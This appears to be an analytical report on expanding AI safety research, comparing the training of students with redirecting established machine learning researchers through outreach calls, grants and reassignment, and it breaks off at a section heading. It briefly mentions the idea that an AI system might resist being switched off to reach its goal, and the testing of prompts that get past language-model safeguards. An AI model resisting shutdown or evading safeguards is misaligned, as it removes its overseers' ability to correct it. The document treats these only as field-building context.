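The organizer admitted to thinking short timelines much less likely than most other organizers did, and suspected that the argument came from this view. The argument can still be sound. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on planning for different AI timelines, distinguishes the likelihood of a date from a plan's leverage, which is how much good the plan would do if that date were right. A plan's value depends on both. By the note's estimate, outreach to students is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045.

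The case for training beginners depends partly on how likely transformative AI is to arrive late. Suppose an organizer can spend a year either training beginners or helping graduate students refocus. Suppose also that helping graduate students is worth 1 whenever transformative AI arrives, while training beginners is worth nothing if it arrives soon and *k* if it arrives late. If the probability of a late arrival is *p*, training beginners is worth *p* × *k* on average, so it is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/*k*. If training beginners would be worth twice as much as helping graduate students in the late case, the probability of a late arrival has to be above 50 percent. If it would be worth five times as much, the probability has to be above 20 percent.

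In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. That leaves an 80 percent chance of longer timelines, so beginners would need to be worth only 1.25 times as much as the graduate students. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, now gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, with about a 37 percent chance that it arrives after January 2033. Beginners would then have to be worth 2.7 times as much. If both groups ended up equally good, the organizer would need to bring nearly three beginners into research for every graduate student. The two forecasts use different definitions and cutoffs, but even Kokotajlo's doesn't rule out training students.

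The organizer might still do better with the graduate students. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful on longer ones, but thought the reverse was less true. Ord adds that AI safety will probably be less neglected later, which gives work done now an extra advantage that can outweigh the risk of finishing too late. But longer timelines give today's students time to train others. The University of Chicago organizer's argument is also specific to a student group, which has students and probably can't do much else with its time. A funder who could pay a professor instead would need a separate reason to choose the group.

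### Students who could be ready in time

Some students would arrive in time, and the examples in Bergal's essay suggest which ones could do useful work within a year. Max Nadeau learned practical machine learning at Harvard, then had three weeks to master the material for a Redwood bootcamp where he would be a teaching assistant. That led to an internship, for which he took a semester off. Adam Kaufman met Shlegeris at a retreat for Harvard's AI safety group, worked at Redwood through MATS, and took time off from his degree to stay. Both had technical ability, met senior researchers in person and were willing to interrupt their studies, and three students at the University of Chicago dropped out of theirs.

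Graduate students may move just as quickly if they already know how to run experiments and mainly have to change what they study. At Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, more than 95 percent of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with the group already had some exposure to technical research. The group reports that more than 15 members found AI safety roles in 2025–26, but calls it an outlier year.

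New researchers who do useful work within a year may also still be far from ready to do independent research. Nanda described his first internship as "kind of useless impact wise" and his second as not particularly impactful, though they taught him real skills and convinced him he could have a career in the field. He found the work that suited him at Anthropic, under an experienced mentor.

AI systems may shorten the learning period. One commenter on Bergal's essay thought capable newcomers would use them to fill gaps in their knowledge. Another expected much research work to become managing AI agents, and thought an agent could soon replace any manager who didn't know enough about safety. If so, a student with a year of research experience could benefit greatly, while a first-year student who can't yet program may find that the easier jobs have gone.

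## How many established researchers will move, and what it costs

Anyone can try to persuade or pay established researchers to work on AI safety, and employers can also reassign their own staff. Persuasion is the cheapest to try. The most detailed record of an attempt comes from Arkose, a nonprofit that held one-to-one calls with experienced machine learning professionals from December 2023 to June 2025.

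### Arkose's calls

Arkose emailed 200 to 500 people a week and invited them to book a call. It found many of them through their papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine learning conferences. Of those emailed, 2.3 percent responded. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average. The caller explained why some researchers fear catastrophic harm from AI, suggested safety problems close to the person's own specialty, and described grants and jobs that might suit them. Arkose found that it often helped to point out that AI safety was a serious field with papers at top conferences and money for research. The caller often went through the funds open at the time with professors. Only 4 percent of people had a second or third call, but Arkose kept a list of 41 experts it could introduce people to, and 114 people set goals for it to check on later.

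Arkose spoke to 311 people, 179 of whom it reached by emailing conference authors. The rest came by other routes, such as referrals from MATS and 80,000 Hours, and generally knew more about AI safety already. The emailed group is the better test of redirecting, because fewer of them would have found the field on their own. In spring 2025, Arkose judged that 46 percent of the emailed group had known nothing about AI safety before the call and another 25 percent had been largely unfamiliar with it. Arkose also invited engineers and postdocs, so probably a good deal fewer than 311 were established researchers.

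The published figures are not quite consistent. Even at 200 emails a week, a year and a half of invitations comes to more than 15,000. A response rate of 2.3 percent would then mean over 350 responses, about twice the number of calls that came from email. Presumably some people replied but never booked a call, or nobody sent invitations in some weeks. Either way, each of these calls took at least 40 emails to arrange, and perhaps more than 80.

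Calls also became harder to get. The response rate fell from 2.9 percent to 1.7 percent after Victoria Brook took over from the founder, Vael Gates, in 2024. Arkose gave two likely reasons. It had ranked its contacts in late 2023 and was now reaching people it thought less likely to be interested, and Brook worked on British time, so Americans could only have calls in the morning. If the ranking was the main cause, recruiters should expect each further researcher to cost more to reach than the last. Arkose thought relatively few people were worth contacting, and that with another person making calls it could hold at most 800 calls a year.

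### What people did after a call

Of the people Arkose spoke to, 52 percent gave feedback immediately after their first call, and 78 percent of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. About 126 people said this, or 41 percent of everyone Arkose spoke to.

These 126 people did not necessarily change careers. They filled in the form before they had time to do much, and "involvement" could mean reading a few papers. Those who enjoyed the call may have been more likely to answer, and some may have overstated its effect to be polite. Speeding up a move that someone would have made anyway is also a smaller effect than causing a new one. In an earlier batch of 115 responses to Arkose, the most common estimate, from 42 people, was that the call had sped them up by one to three months. Another three said it had changed their trajectory too much to quantify. If all 42 had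 started full-time safety research two months sooner, the field would have gained seven years of research in total, but nobody has shown how many did.

A second form, sent six months after the call, was a better test. Twelve people had answered it when Arkose applied for money through Manifund, a website where projects seek donations. Five had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done. Arkose had held 223 calls by then, though many were too recent for the six-month form. Twelve answers are too few to give a rate, and people who had done something were probably more likely to reply, but the answers do suggest that a single call sometimes leads to research. Of 14 people who gave feedback on an introduction to an expert, 9 had spoken to the expert within six weeks, and all 9 found the contact valuable.

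A reader later asked whether anyone had tracked career changes or publications. Arkose answered that specific successes were hard to share because it was cautious about privacy, and pointed to a graph of the six-month responses.

The cost per call depends on which expenses are included. Arkose expected to need $300,000 to run for a year, or about $1,000 per call. It had also received $683,000 in mid-2023, which it expected to last until May or June 2025. If it spent all of that, it spent an average of about $2,200 on each of the 311 people, including setting up the organization and running a website of papers, jobs and potential supervisors.

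Suppose that one call in 50 led to a lasting move that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Redirecting a researcher would then cost $50,000 to $110,000, which is less than the lowest salary on the MATS Residency. If only one call in 500 did, it would cost $500,000 to $1.1 million. Both rates are invented, but the published evidence doesn't rule out either. Arkose itself wrote that its project could fail because changing direction mid-career might be too much to ask of people who had only just heard about the risks.

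In May 2025 Arkose appealed for another $200,000, which it said would pay for 300 to 800 more calls over the next year. It had applied to all the major funders interested in AI safety field-building, and several had said it was close to meeting their bar. Arkose then closed for lack of funding. Funders gave it very little feedback, and often none, so the closure is poor evidence about whether the calls worked.

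### Earlier interviews and a reading survey

Gates began by interviewing 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, all of whom had papers at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Their forecasts of AGI were mostly distant, which is why short timelines make a poor opening argument. Only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Gates explained the alignment problem and the idea that an AI system might resist being switched off because that would stop it from reaching its goal, then asked whether they would be interested in working on alignment.

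Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 and got 82 replies, according to a retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub, the outreach project Gates ran before Arkose. Of the 82, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 said it had caused them to take new actions in their work. The retrospective doesn't describe those actions, which could range from a new project to an extra paragraph in a paper.

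A small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, tested whether reading could have the same effect. The AI Safety Field Building Hub gave researchers a five-hour survey on introductory AI safety texts, and 28 completed it. They were chosen at random from researchers with papers at the three main conferences in 2021, but those willing to spend five hours on a survey are probably not representative. They preferred texts aimed at machine learning researchers, which tended to be written by other machine learning researchers and were more technical and less philosophical.

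Afterwards, two of the 28 seemed highly interested in alignment and six fairly interested, while two seemed annoyed. Gates thought this ratio was "not great" and wanted better results before running a larger survey. With so few people, one or two different reactions would have changed the ratio considerably. The texts that researchers like best may leave out the most pressing concerns. A commenter on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* hoped somebody could write texts that state those concerns directly and still persuade machine learning researchers.

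Some academics distrust the recruiting. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion". She also calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students. A professor whose best applicants all want to work on safety has a reason to take it up even without outreach. Established researchers may therefore be more willing to move now than in 2022, but outreach programs should then get less credit for those who do.

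### Paying scientists to change direction

The most careful estimate of how much money it takes to redirect a scientist comes from medicine, in the economist Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, usually lets scientists propose whatever they want to study. It also issues targeted calls, each of which sets aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children. Myers treated these calls as offers of money in return for a change of subject. Some scientists would have to change their research a good deal to apply and others hardly at all, so he could use their decisions to estimate how much money it takes to get them to change.

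The model in the paper's online appendix describes a scientist's decision to apply roughly as follows:

*Entry* = *F*(*s*) + *G*(*p*) + *δn* + *γX* + error

Here *s* is the similarity between the scientist's earlier papers and the call, *p* is the money available, *n* is the number of competitors the scientist expects, and *X* covers other features of the call. Myers measured similarity with an algorithm that scores two documents highly if they often use the same rare terms. The function *F* describes how the chance of applying rises with similarity, and *G* describes how it rises with money. Comparing the two effects gives the extra money scientists would need to apply to a call further from their own work.

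A larger sum attracts more applicants, which lowers everyone's chance of winning, so scientists can look less interested in money than they are. When Myers accounted for this, his estimate of how strongly money attracts scientists nearly doubled. His data covered over 20 million pairs of scientists and funding calls, and the average chance that a given scientist would apply to a given call was about 1 in 1,800.

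Researchers mostly applied for funding to do something close to what they already did, and this similarity still mattered far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of a paper it published, reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity to a funding call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

In the published version, scientists need a fourfold increase in expected funding (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it) to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work. One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Its next project might be a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a project one standard deviation further away might be a DNA vaccine against SIV, the monkey relative of HIV.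 The team would want four times the expected funding to choose SIV over dengue, though most people outside medicine would struggle to see this as a change of subject.

The average first-year award in one sample was about $400,000, so a fourfold increase at the same odds would bring it to about $1.6 million. Prepublication versions give dollar estimates of a similar size. A draft abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the price of one standard deviation at an extra $1 million a year. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30 percent. The published abstract says only that even a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding in expectation", and the fourfold ratio is the safer figure.

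The same 2019 article compares scientists who won targeted grants with others whose proposals were equally good but less likely to be funded because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. Myers suggests that a lasting change of focus may need much larger sums.

But targeted grants weren't necessarily bad value. Their first-year awards were about 9 percent larger than open ones in the same research area and period, and about 22 percent larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. The applicants were also more productive, which Myers concludes may more than offset the extra cost. That is uncertain, because in one of his checks, which measured the prestige of the journals that grant winners published in, the advantage of targeted grants disappeared once he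 controlled for the funding group and for details of the project and the people. Either way, a funder can attract good scientists with a targeted call, but it can't expect most of them to move far.

### From biomedicine to machine learning

The dollar figures probably don't apply to AI safety. A single piece of biomedical lab equipment routinely costs over $100,000, and a new topic may require different equipment. A machine learning researcher can usually study safety with the processors and much of the software they already use. But AI companies pay far more than universities, so a grant that would persuade a biologist to change topics might not persuade a scientist at one of those companies.

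Other obstacles to changing fields probably do carry over. In any science, specialized knowledge, a taste for certain problems and the opinion of colleagues keep people in their subject. I expect similarity to matter here too, so a call for safety research will mainly attract people whose work is already close to it. Someone who studies why neural networks fail on unfamiliar data is much closer than someone who makes chips run faster. The AI Security Institute sorts its alignment questions by academic discipline, which makes sense because it helps researchers find the questions closest to their own work.

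The NIH estimates also leave out persuasion, because they assume that scientists' opinions of a topic stay fixed and only money can overcome them. A researcher who becomes convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe might want to change subject without any extra pay, and some would accept less. Outreach and grants may therefore work better together, since persuasion reduces the amount a grant has to pay. NIH staff also told Myers that they often used targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so some of the extra money may have compensated scientists for working on subjects they found unattractive, as many academics have found AI safety, rather than for the switch itself.

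Ordinary grants don't pay researchers to change fields. Myers wrote in 2019 that he knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus, because funders nearly always expect new research in return. A professor who changes fields on an ordinary grant therefore has to learn the new subject while already producing results in it. The residencies at MATS and Anthropic come closer to what Myers had in mind, since they pay experienced people for some months of learning and early work, but they move the researcher without the rest of the laboratory.

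*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that funding researchers to move away from familiar areas could lower the impact of their work, and cites the view that the best way to promote a topic is to give more resources to people already working on it. In a large field, funders could sensibly follow that advice and not recruit from distant areas. But only hundreds of people work on AI safety, and many of them already have funding, so a funder with a large new sum would soon run out of people to support.

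### Grants for academics who are new to AI safety

Several funders have tried to bring established academics into AI safety with grants. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, divided about $7 million, mostly donated by Elon Musk, among 37 projects. In December 2023 OpenAI, together with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants and welcomed applicants who had never worked on alignment. The UK's Alignment Project followed in 2025.

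These grants are small compared with the NIH estimates. The Future of Life Institute's averaged about $190,000. The Alignment Project's first 60 awards averaged at most £450,000, since its total funding was £27 million. Grants of this size can support a doctoral student or a postdoc, which is enough for a partial shift, but they would rarely redirect a whole laboratory if machine learning researchers were as reluctant to move as biomedical scientists. So most of the recipients were probably close to safety already, or wanted to work on it and lacked the money.

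It is hard to tell from the list of grants how much new work they paid for, because titles and summaries describe what professors promised to do, not what they would have done with another funder's money. For example, a professor who studies how to make a classifier recognize that it is uncertain could propose the same project to a safety funder as a way to stop AI systems from acting on mistaken beliefs, and to an ordinary science agency as a way to improve medical diagnosis. If the agency would have paid for it, the safety funder has changed little except how the project is described. An announcement doesn't show whether that happened or whether the grant kept a useful line of research going that the professor would otherwise have stopped.

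*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) examined large European Union and NIH programs that tried to shift health research toward patients. It compared descriptions of the funded projects with the resulting publications, and found that the programs had changed the projects more than the publications. Scientists may have relabeled the work they were already doing, or they may have meant what they wrote and then fallen back on the methods and data they had. The new kind of research may also have been harder to complete. In any of these cases, it would be unwise for a funder to judge a safety grant program by its project titles.

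A stronger test follows applicants who were turned down. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) studied 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They used software to measure how closely each scientist's papers resembled the text of the call, then compared the changes among winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who hadn't applied. Applicants moved toward the topic more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no faster, on average, than rejected applicants. Differences in how much the groups published didn't explain this.

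This result has two plausible explanations. Writing an application may itself change people, because they read about the topic, have ideas and find collaborators. Mancuso and Broström cite a Swiss study in which applicants went on to draw on a broader range of knowledge whether or not they won. Alternatively, the applicants may already have been moving toward the topic and would have reached it without the call. Comparing them with non-applicants can't separate the two explanations, since scientists decide for themselves whether to apply. If applying changes people, a funder can redirect them simply by announcing a well-chosen call and attracting many proposals, but if the applicants were already moving toward the topic, the call redirects hardly anyone.

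The Swedish and American results also conflict, because Myers found that winning funding did move scientists closer to the topic for a few years. American applicants who lost may have had fewer other ways to pay for the work, and the two studies measured similarity differently. Neither study found that the money had a lasting effect.

It is too early to know whether the Alignment Project's grantees will keep working on safety after their grants end. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team about five months after announcing the Fast Grants, so an academic hoping for a second grant from that team would have had to look elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's grants are old enough to check, but counting the grantees who still work on safety would overstate the grants' effect. Machine learning as a whole has paid far more attention to safety since 2015, so some of those professors would have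 moved anyway.

Safety funders could get better evidence cheaply, because they already have the names of the applicants they rejected. They could measure how closely each applicant's papers matched the topic of the call for proposals before the deadline, and again two and five years later, for both winners and rejected applicants. If the winners moved closer to the topic than the rejected applicants did, and stayed there, the grants probably redirected them. If both groups moved equally, the grants may have done little to change what the winners studied, though they may still have paid for more research. The funders would also need to have someone read a sample of the papers, since software that compares words could mistake a relabeled project for a new one.

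### Reassignment inside companies

An employer can move people much faster than a grantmaker can. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, nearly half as many people as Arkose talked to in a year and a half. The engineers didn't have to look for a new employer, and no charity had to pay them. Anthropic mainly gave up the product work they would otherwise have done.

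But they should not be counted as 150 new safety researchers. That would more than double Anthropic's safety staff, which Glass.ai had counted at 119 earlier in the year. Security engineers protect models and computer systems from theft and intrusion, reliability engineers keep the products running, and privacy engineers protect customers' data. Security work in particular can reduce the risks from AI, because a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model. But an engineer can do any of these jobs well without learning how to make a model pursue the goals people intend. Product engineers also don't usually have an independent research record, so most of them were probably not established researchers.

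The closer case would be a company that moved its capabilities scientists to alignment research. They would already know its models, have access to its computing power and be able to use many of the same methods, so the change should be small. OpenAI's short-lived Superalignment team was partly an attempt to do this. But managers can move scientists back, and a scientist who never wanted to move can leave for a competitor. Outsiders who want more safety research can't order a reassignment, so they have to persuade executives, or governments that can pressure those executives.

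Some staff at AI companies might welcome the chance to move. The 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* shows that people who work at these companies are concerned about the technology they are building. But signing a letter takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to change jobs. A company could find out how many of its worried employees would move by offering them places on its safety teams at the same pay and counting how many accept.

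## How much research skill carries over to a new subject

The best evidence on how hard it is for established researchers to do good work in an unfamiliar subject comes from science as a whole. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared millions of papers and found that a paper tended to have less impact the further its authors had moved from their own recent work. The study doesn't look at AI safety separately.

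### Measuring a change of subject

Hill and colleagues use the journals a paper cites as a guide to its subject. For each author, they count how often the author's papers from the previous three years cited each journal, then do the same for the new paper. This gives two lists of numbers, *a* for the earlier papers and *b* for the new one, with one entry per journal. The distance between them is one minus their cosine similarity:

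*Pivot size* = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The dot product *a* · *b* is the product of the two counts for each journal, summed over all journals. The length ‖*a*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in *a*. Pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them.

Suppose a researcher's recent papers cited a computer vision journal 30 times and a statistics journal 40 times. Their new paper cites the vision journal 4 times and a security journal 3 times. Only the vision journal is on both lists, so *a* · *b* is 30 × 4, or 120. The lengths are 50 and 5, so the cosine similarity is 120/(50 × 5), or 0.48. The pivot size is 1 − 0.48, or 0.52. If a paper has several authors, the study averages their pivot sizes.

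The study gives three examples, all scientists who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020. One had already studied a related coronavirus in camels and had a pivot size of 0.18. Another had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza, and scored 0.51 for a paper on a COVID vaccine. The third had worked mainly on the statistics of crime, and scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic. But that scientist's earlier papers also covered how things spread through networks and how to update a forecast as data arrive, so much of the mathematics probably carried over. Pivot size measures change in what people read and cite, and can miss methods they bring with them. Machine learning researchers who move into safety may well keep most of their methods.

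### The size of the penalty

The study's main measure is whether a paper is a hit, meaning it ranks in the top 5 percent by citations for its field and year. Among 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, 7.4 percent of those with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. Papers with the smallest pivots averaged about 30 percent more citations than the norm for their field and year, while those with the largest averaged about 55 percent fewer.

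Papers with large pivots are also less likely to be published. Of 1.07 million preprints released from 2015 to 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal or other venue within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest did. Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern outside academia. US patents were cited less, and the stock market valued companies' patents less, when the inventors had moved further from their earlier work.

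Part of the gap exists because researchers who make large pivots differ from those who make small ones. Among papers from 2010, an increase in pivot size from 0 to 1 is associated with a chance of a hit that is 7.8 percentage points lower. Comparing each researcher's papers only with one another reduces this gap to 5.3 points. In a sample of authors with several papers in the same field and journal, the same adjustment reduces it from 7.5 points to 4.1. Differences between researchers account for a third to nearly half of the raw gap. Comparing only papers that the same person published in the same journal reduces the remaining gap by another quarter, so some of it may come from reaching a less suitable audience.

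In a comparison across researchers, the penalty also seems to grow slightly over a career, by a tenth of a percentage point a year, from about 6.4 points at the start to about 8.4 after 20 years. When the study instead compares each researcher's own papers, the penalty is smaller for more experienced researchers. Among those who had each published five papers in the previous three years, it was 5.0 points for researchers who had started publishing one to three years earlier and 3.1 points for those with at least ten years' experience. These samples are much smaller, and the difference could be due to chance. Neither result suggests that professors are much worse at changing subject than people near the start of their careers.

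An earlier study, *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more than average later. This doesn't show that switching made the senior scientists productive. They may have had groups large enough to cover several topics, while young scientists who keep switching may be abandoning failed projects.

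### Evidence from retractions

Scientists usually choose when to change subjects, and they may do so because their work is already going badly. To get around this, Hill and colleagues studied what happened to scientists when a journal retracted a paper they had been building on. They followed scientists who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers before its retraction, leaving out the papers' own authors. The comparison group had cited other papers from the same journal and year, and had published at a similar rate.

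After the retraction, scientists who had cited the paper more than once moved further from their earlier work than the comparison group did. Their average pivot size rose by 0.037, and their chance of writing a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points. Among everyone who had cited the paper at least once, pivot size rose by 0.025 and the chance of a hit fell by 0.4 points. The people who relied more on the retracted work moved further and had a larger drop in hits, which supports the view that moving causes some of the drop.

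The size of the effect is less certain. If retractions hurt researchers only by making them change subject, a full pivot would reduce the chance of a hit by 16 to 19 percentage points, several times the estimate from researchers' own papers. But a retraction can also ruin work in progress or make readers doubt related papers. In a smaller test on 843 psychologists who had repeatedly cited findings that later failed to replicate, the same method implies that a full pivot would reduce the chance by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Either the estimate is very noisy or the failed replications hurt these people in other ways. Retractions also drive people out of a subject, while a safety recruiter can offer researchers a particular problem and time to prepare.

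### What happened during COVID-19

COVID-19 research is the closest parallel to an urgent call for scientists to work on AI safety. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 from 2020. Most had had little time to collect citations, so the team judged them by how often earlier papers in the same journal had become hits.

Papers on COVID-19 generally had more impact than other papers, which Nature Asia's summary of the study attributes to the demand for information. But COVID papers had less impact when their authors had moved further from their previous work, and for large moves this penalty offset much of the gain. Among COVID papers, larger moves went with lower impact in about 60 percent of fields, compared with 90 percent for other papers that year, though some fields had few COVID papers to compare.

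Established scientists were willing to move into COVID research. In about four-fifths of fields, scientists who published on COVID had, on average, longer careers and more successful earlier work than those who didn't. They also worked in larger teams, with about 1.5 more coauthors than was normal in their fields, and more often with people they hadn't published with before. Larger teams and new coauthors were associated with higher impact, but the penalty for moving further from earlier work remained. A redirected researcher may therefore do better with a collaborator who already knows AI safety, but may still lose some impact by moving.

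The comparison with AI safety has limits. Epidemiologists already accepted that the virus existed, while many machine learning researchers doubt that transformative AI is near. Editors were also eager for papers on COVID-19, which may have helped scientists from distant fields publish weak work. The study covers only the first year, when newcomers were still learning. Someone who moved in 2020 and stayed could have been much better at the work by 2023.

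### How far machine learning researchers would have to move

Much AI safety research already appears at the main machine learning conferences. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, or from about 35 papers to nearly 1,300. About 94 percent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, which machine learning researchers already know how to use. Silva considers this a weakness because such metrics are poor evidence of harm to actual people, especially Black communities. However, the wide use of these metrics suggests that much of the work requires familiar skills.

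The distance also depends on what counts as safety. Silva counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and put most work on making narrower systems reliable in a separate category. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, uses a broader definition. It mapped the terms that appeared together in titles and abstracts, and found one group of papers on resistance to noisy data, accuracy, and how well models generalize beyond the examples they learned from, which are ordinary machine learning problems. Under this definition, some machine learning researchers already work on safety, so they would hardly have to change subject, and a funder would gain little by redirecting them.

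Nobody can use the pivot penalty to calculate how much a machine learning researcher would lose by changing subject. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and databases treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal. A researcher who cites papers from this year's conference instead of last year's can therefore appear to have changed subject. Hill and colleagues found that larger pivots were associated with higher impact in ten small fields, the three largest of which were in computing. The bigger computing fields showed the usual penalty, but the measure is still a poor guide to how far a machine learning researcher has moved.

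### Near and far moves

Robustness research is close to some AI safety work. A researcher who has tried to fool image classifiers with altered pictures could test whether carefully written prompts can get past a language model's safeguards. They would already know how to design an attack and why a defense that stops weak attacks may fail against a stronger one. They would mainly need to learn how language models work and which failures could cause serious harm. Interpretability research can be just as close. Someone who has studied how a network recognizes objects could use similar methods to find out how a language model represents a false statement.

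Conceptual alignment is much further from most machine learning research. Researchers in this area try to work out what it would mean for a very capable AI system to have the right goals, and how attempts to give it those goals could go wrong. They often do this before anyone can build such a system. A professor who is good at running experiments may have no data to work with and no agreed test for a good answer. Their general judgment, such as knowing when to abandon an idea, might still help, but they could spend years learning which ideas are promising. Some philosophers and mathematicians may have less to learn.

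The closest figure in the study is for scientists who move from one of 22 broad fields to another, such as from physics to biology. Their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to 0.7 when they switch, which Hill and colleagues associate with a fall of about 40 percent in the chance of a high-impact paper. They therefore keep more than half of their earlier chance of such a paper, but not necessarily more than half of their skill, because some joined teams that already knew the new field.

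Researchers keep more of their skill when the new subject is close to their old one, but it is also easier for them to relabel existing work as safety research. Funders should look for the smallest change of subject that leads to a useful project the researcher wouldn't otherwise have taken on. For example, they might ask a robustness researcher to test a safeguard that a company plans to rely on, with the company's help and a clear standard for when the safeguard has failed.

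### When changing subject pays

Larger moves don't always reduce impact. Bao and colleagues found that during the deep learning revolution, machine learning researchers who moved further had more impact per paper but published less. The gain in impact was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew over the rest of the decade. Researchers published about 0.28 fewer papers a year at two leading conferences for each ten-point fall in similarity.

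Bao and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the advantage to the popularity of deep learning topics. They also warn that the researchers who moved furthest may have been the ones whose skills transferred best. Researchers whose work was already close to deep learning published slightly more after 2013 than those further away, which again suggests that starting closer to the new subject helps.

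The results differ from the pivot penalty partly because the whole field was changing. Reviewers, employers and readers increasingly wanted deep learning, so researchers who stuck with older methods fell behind. AI safety is growing fast, but at 6.4 percent of papers it is far less dominant. A professor who moves now could benefit if safety becomes central to machine learning, but can't count on it. If transformative AI is only three years away, rewards that take longer to appear won't help much with recruiting.

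Citations are also a poor measure of how useful safety work is. A careful test might lead a company to drop a dangerous plan even if hardly anyone cites it, and a popular benchmark might collect thousands of citations without making any system safer. Researchers who change subject also lose readers who know their earlier work, which can reduce citations even if the new work is just as good. The results on patents and unpublished preprints suggest that lost readers don't explain the whole penalty. It is reasonable to expect a larger penalty for long moves in safety too, but the study can't show how much useful safety research would be lost.

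### The missing comparison with newcomers

The choice between redirecting and training depends on how a redirected researcher compares with a new one, and Hill and colleagues don't make that comparison. Everyone in their sample had published at least five papers. They compare these researchers with each other and with their own other work, so even a large penalty for changing subject might leave an established researcher more productive than someone who has just finished training. For example, if a new researcher did 30 percent as much useful work in a year as an established one, the established researcher could lose half of their output and still do more.

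New researchers may have to change subject as well. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), Xiang, David and colleagues studied 171,347 applications for doctorates at a large American research university. Nearly 39 percent of applicants wanted to study a different subject from their previous degree. About 15 percent of all applicants were admitted, and after accounting for grades and other qualifications, the average change of subject was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission. Among those who enrolled, it was associated with a 10.7 percent lower rate of graduating at any given time. Students who changed subject published about as much as other students and got similar numbers of citations.

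These disadvantages look modest, but they aren't directly comparable with the pivot penalty because the publication results cover only students who enrolled, after admissions committees had turned away most applicants. Having a recommender in the new field appeared to remove about three-quarters of the admission penalty, although that result wasn't statistically significant on the study's main measure. If the effect is real, a recommendation from a safety researcher might help a physics student as much as another course would. The study does show that changing fields can put even newcomers at a disadvantage.

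How long the penalty lasts also matters. The main measure compares each paper with the author's previous three years of work, so someone who changes subject and stays will soon have a new baseline. Their first safety paper may count as a large pivot and their tenth as a small one. Hill and colleagues leave these longer shifts for future research. If a redirected researcher lost half of their output for two years and then fully recovered, the move would reduce their total output by a third over three years but by only a tenth over ten.

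### Having the right people in place

Hill and colleagues stress the value of having people with suitable skills before a crisis. The scientist who had studied a coronavirus in camels could start working on COVID-19 almost immediately, and nobody could have trained a replacement in a few weeks. This also supports training AI safety researchers before the field urgently needs them, especially in areas such as conceptual alignment, where few established machine learning researchers could become useful quickly. Because funders can't be sure which skills will matter, they would have to support several kinds of work and accept that some of it won't be needed.

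One argument for redirecting some established researchers early is that a professor who starts on safety now could be working close to the most important problems in a few years, even if the first move is difficult. If there is too little time for that, funders should concentrate on people whose work is already close to safety, such as those who study robustness or interpretability. A general appeal to professors in every part of machine learning would bring in many people whose work is much further from it.

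Recruiters could look for these people by comparing the text of researchers' recent papers with descriptions of particular safety problems. Bao and colleagues measured change by comparing the meaning of titles and abstracts, which avoids the difficulty with conference proceedings. A safety researcher would still have to read the best matches.

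## What established researchers did after they moved

Individual careers can show why a researcher took up AI safety, how soon they produced anything, and whether they stayed, which averages over millions of papers can't. Scott Aaronson, David Duvenaud, Samuel Bowman and Yoshua Bengio were all professors with long records in other subjects, and public sources describe their moves in some detail.

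### A theorist who went on leave

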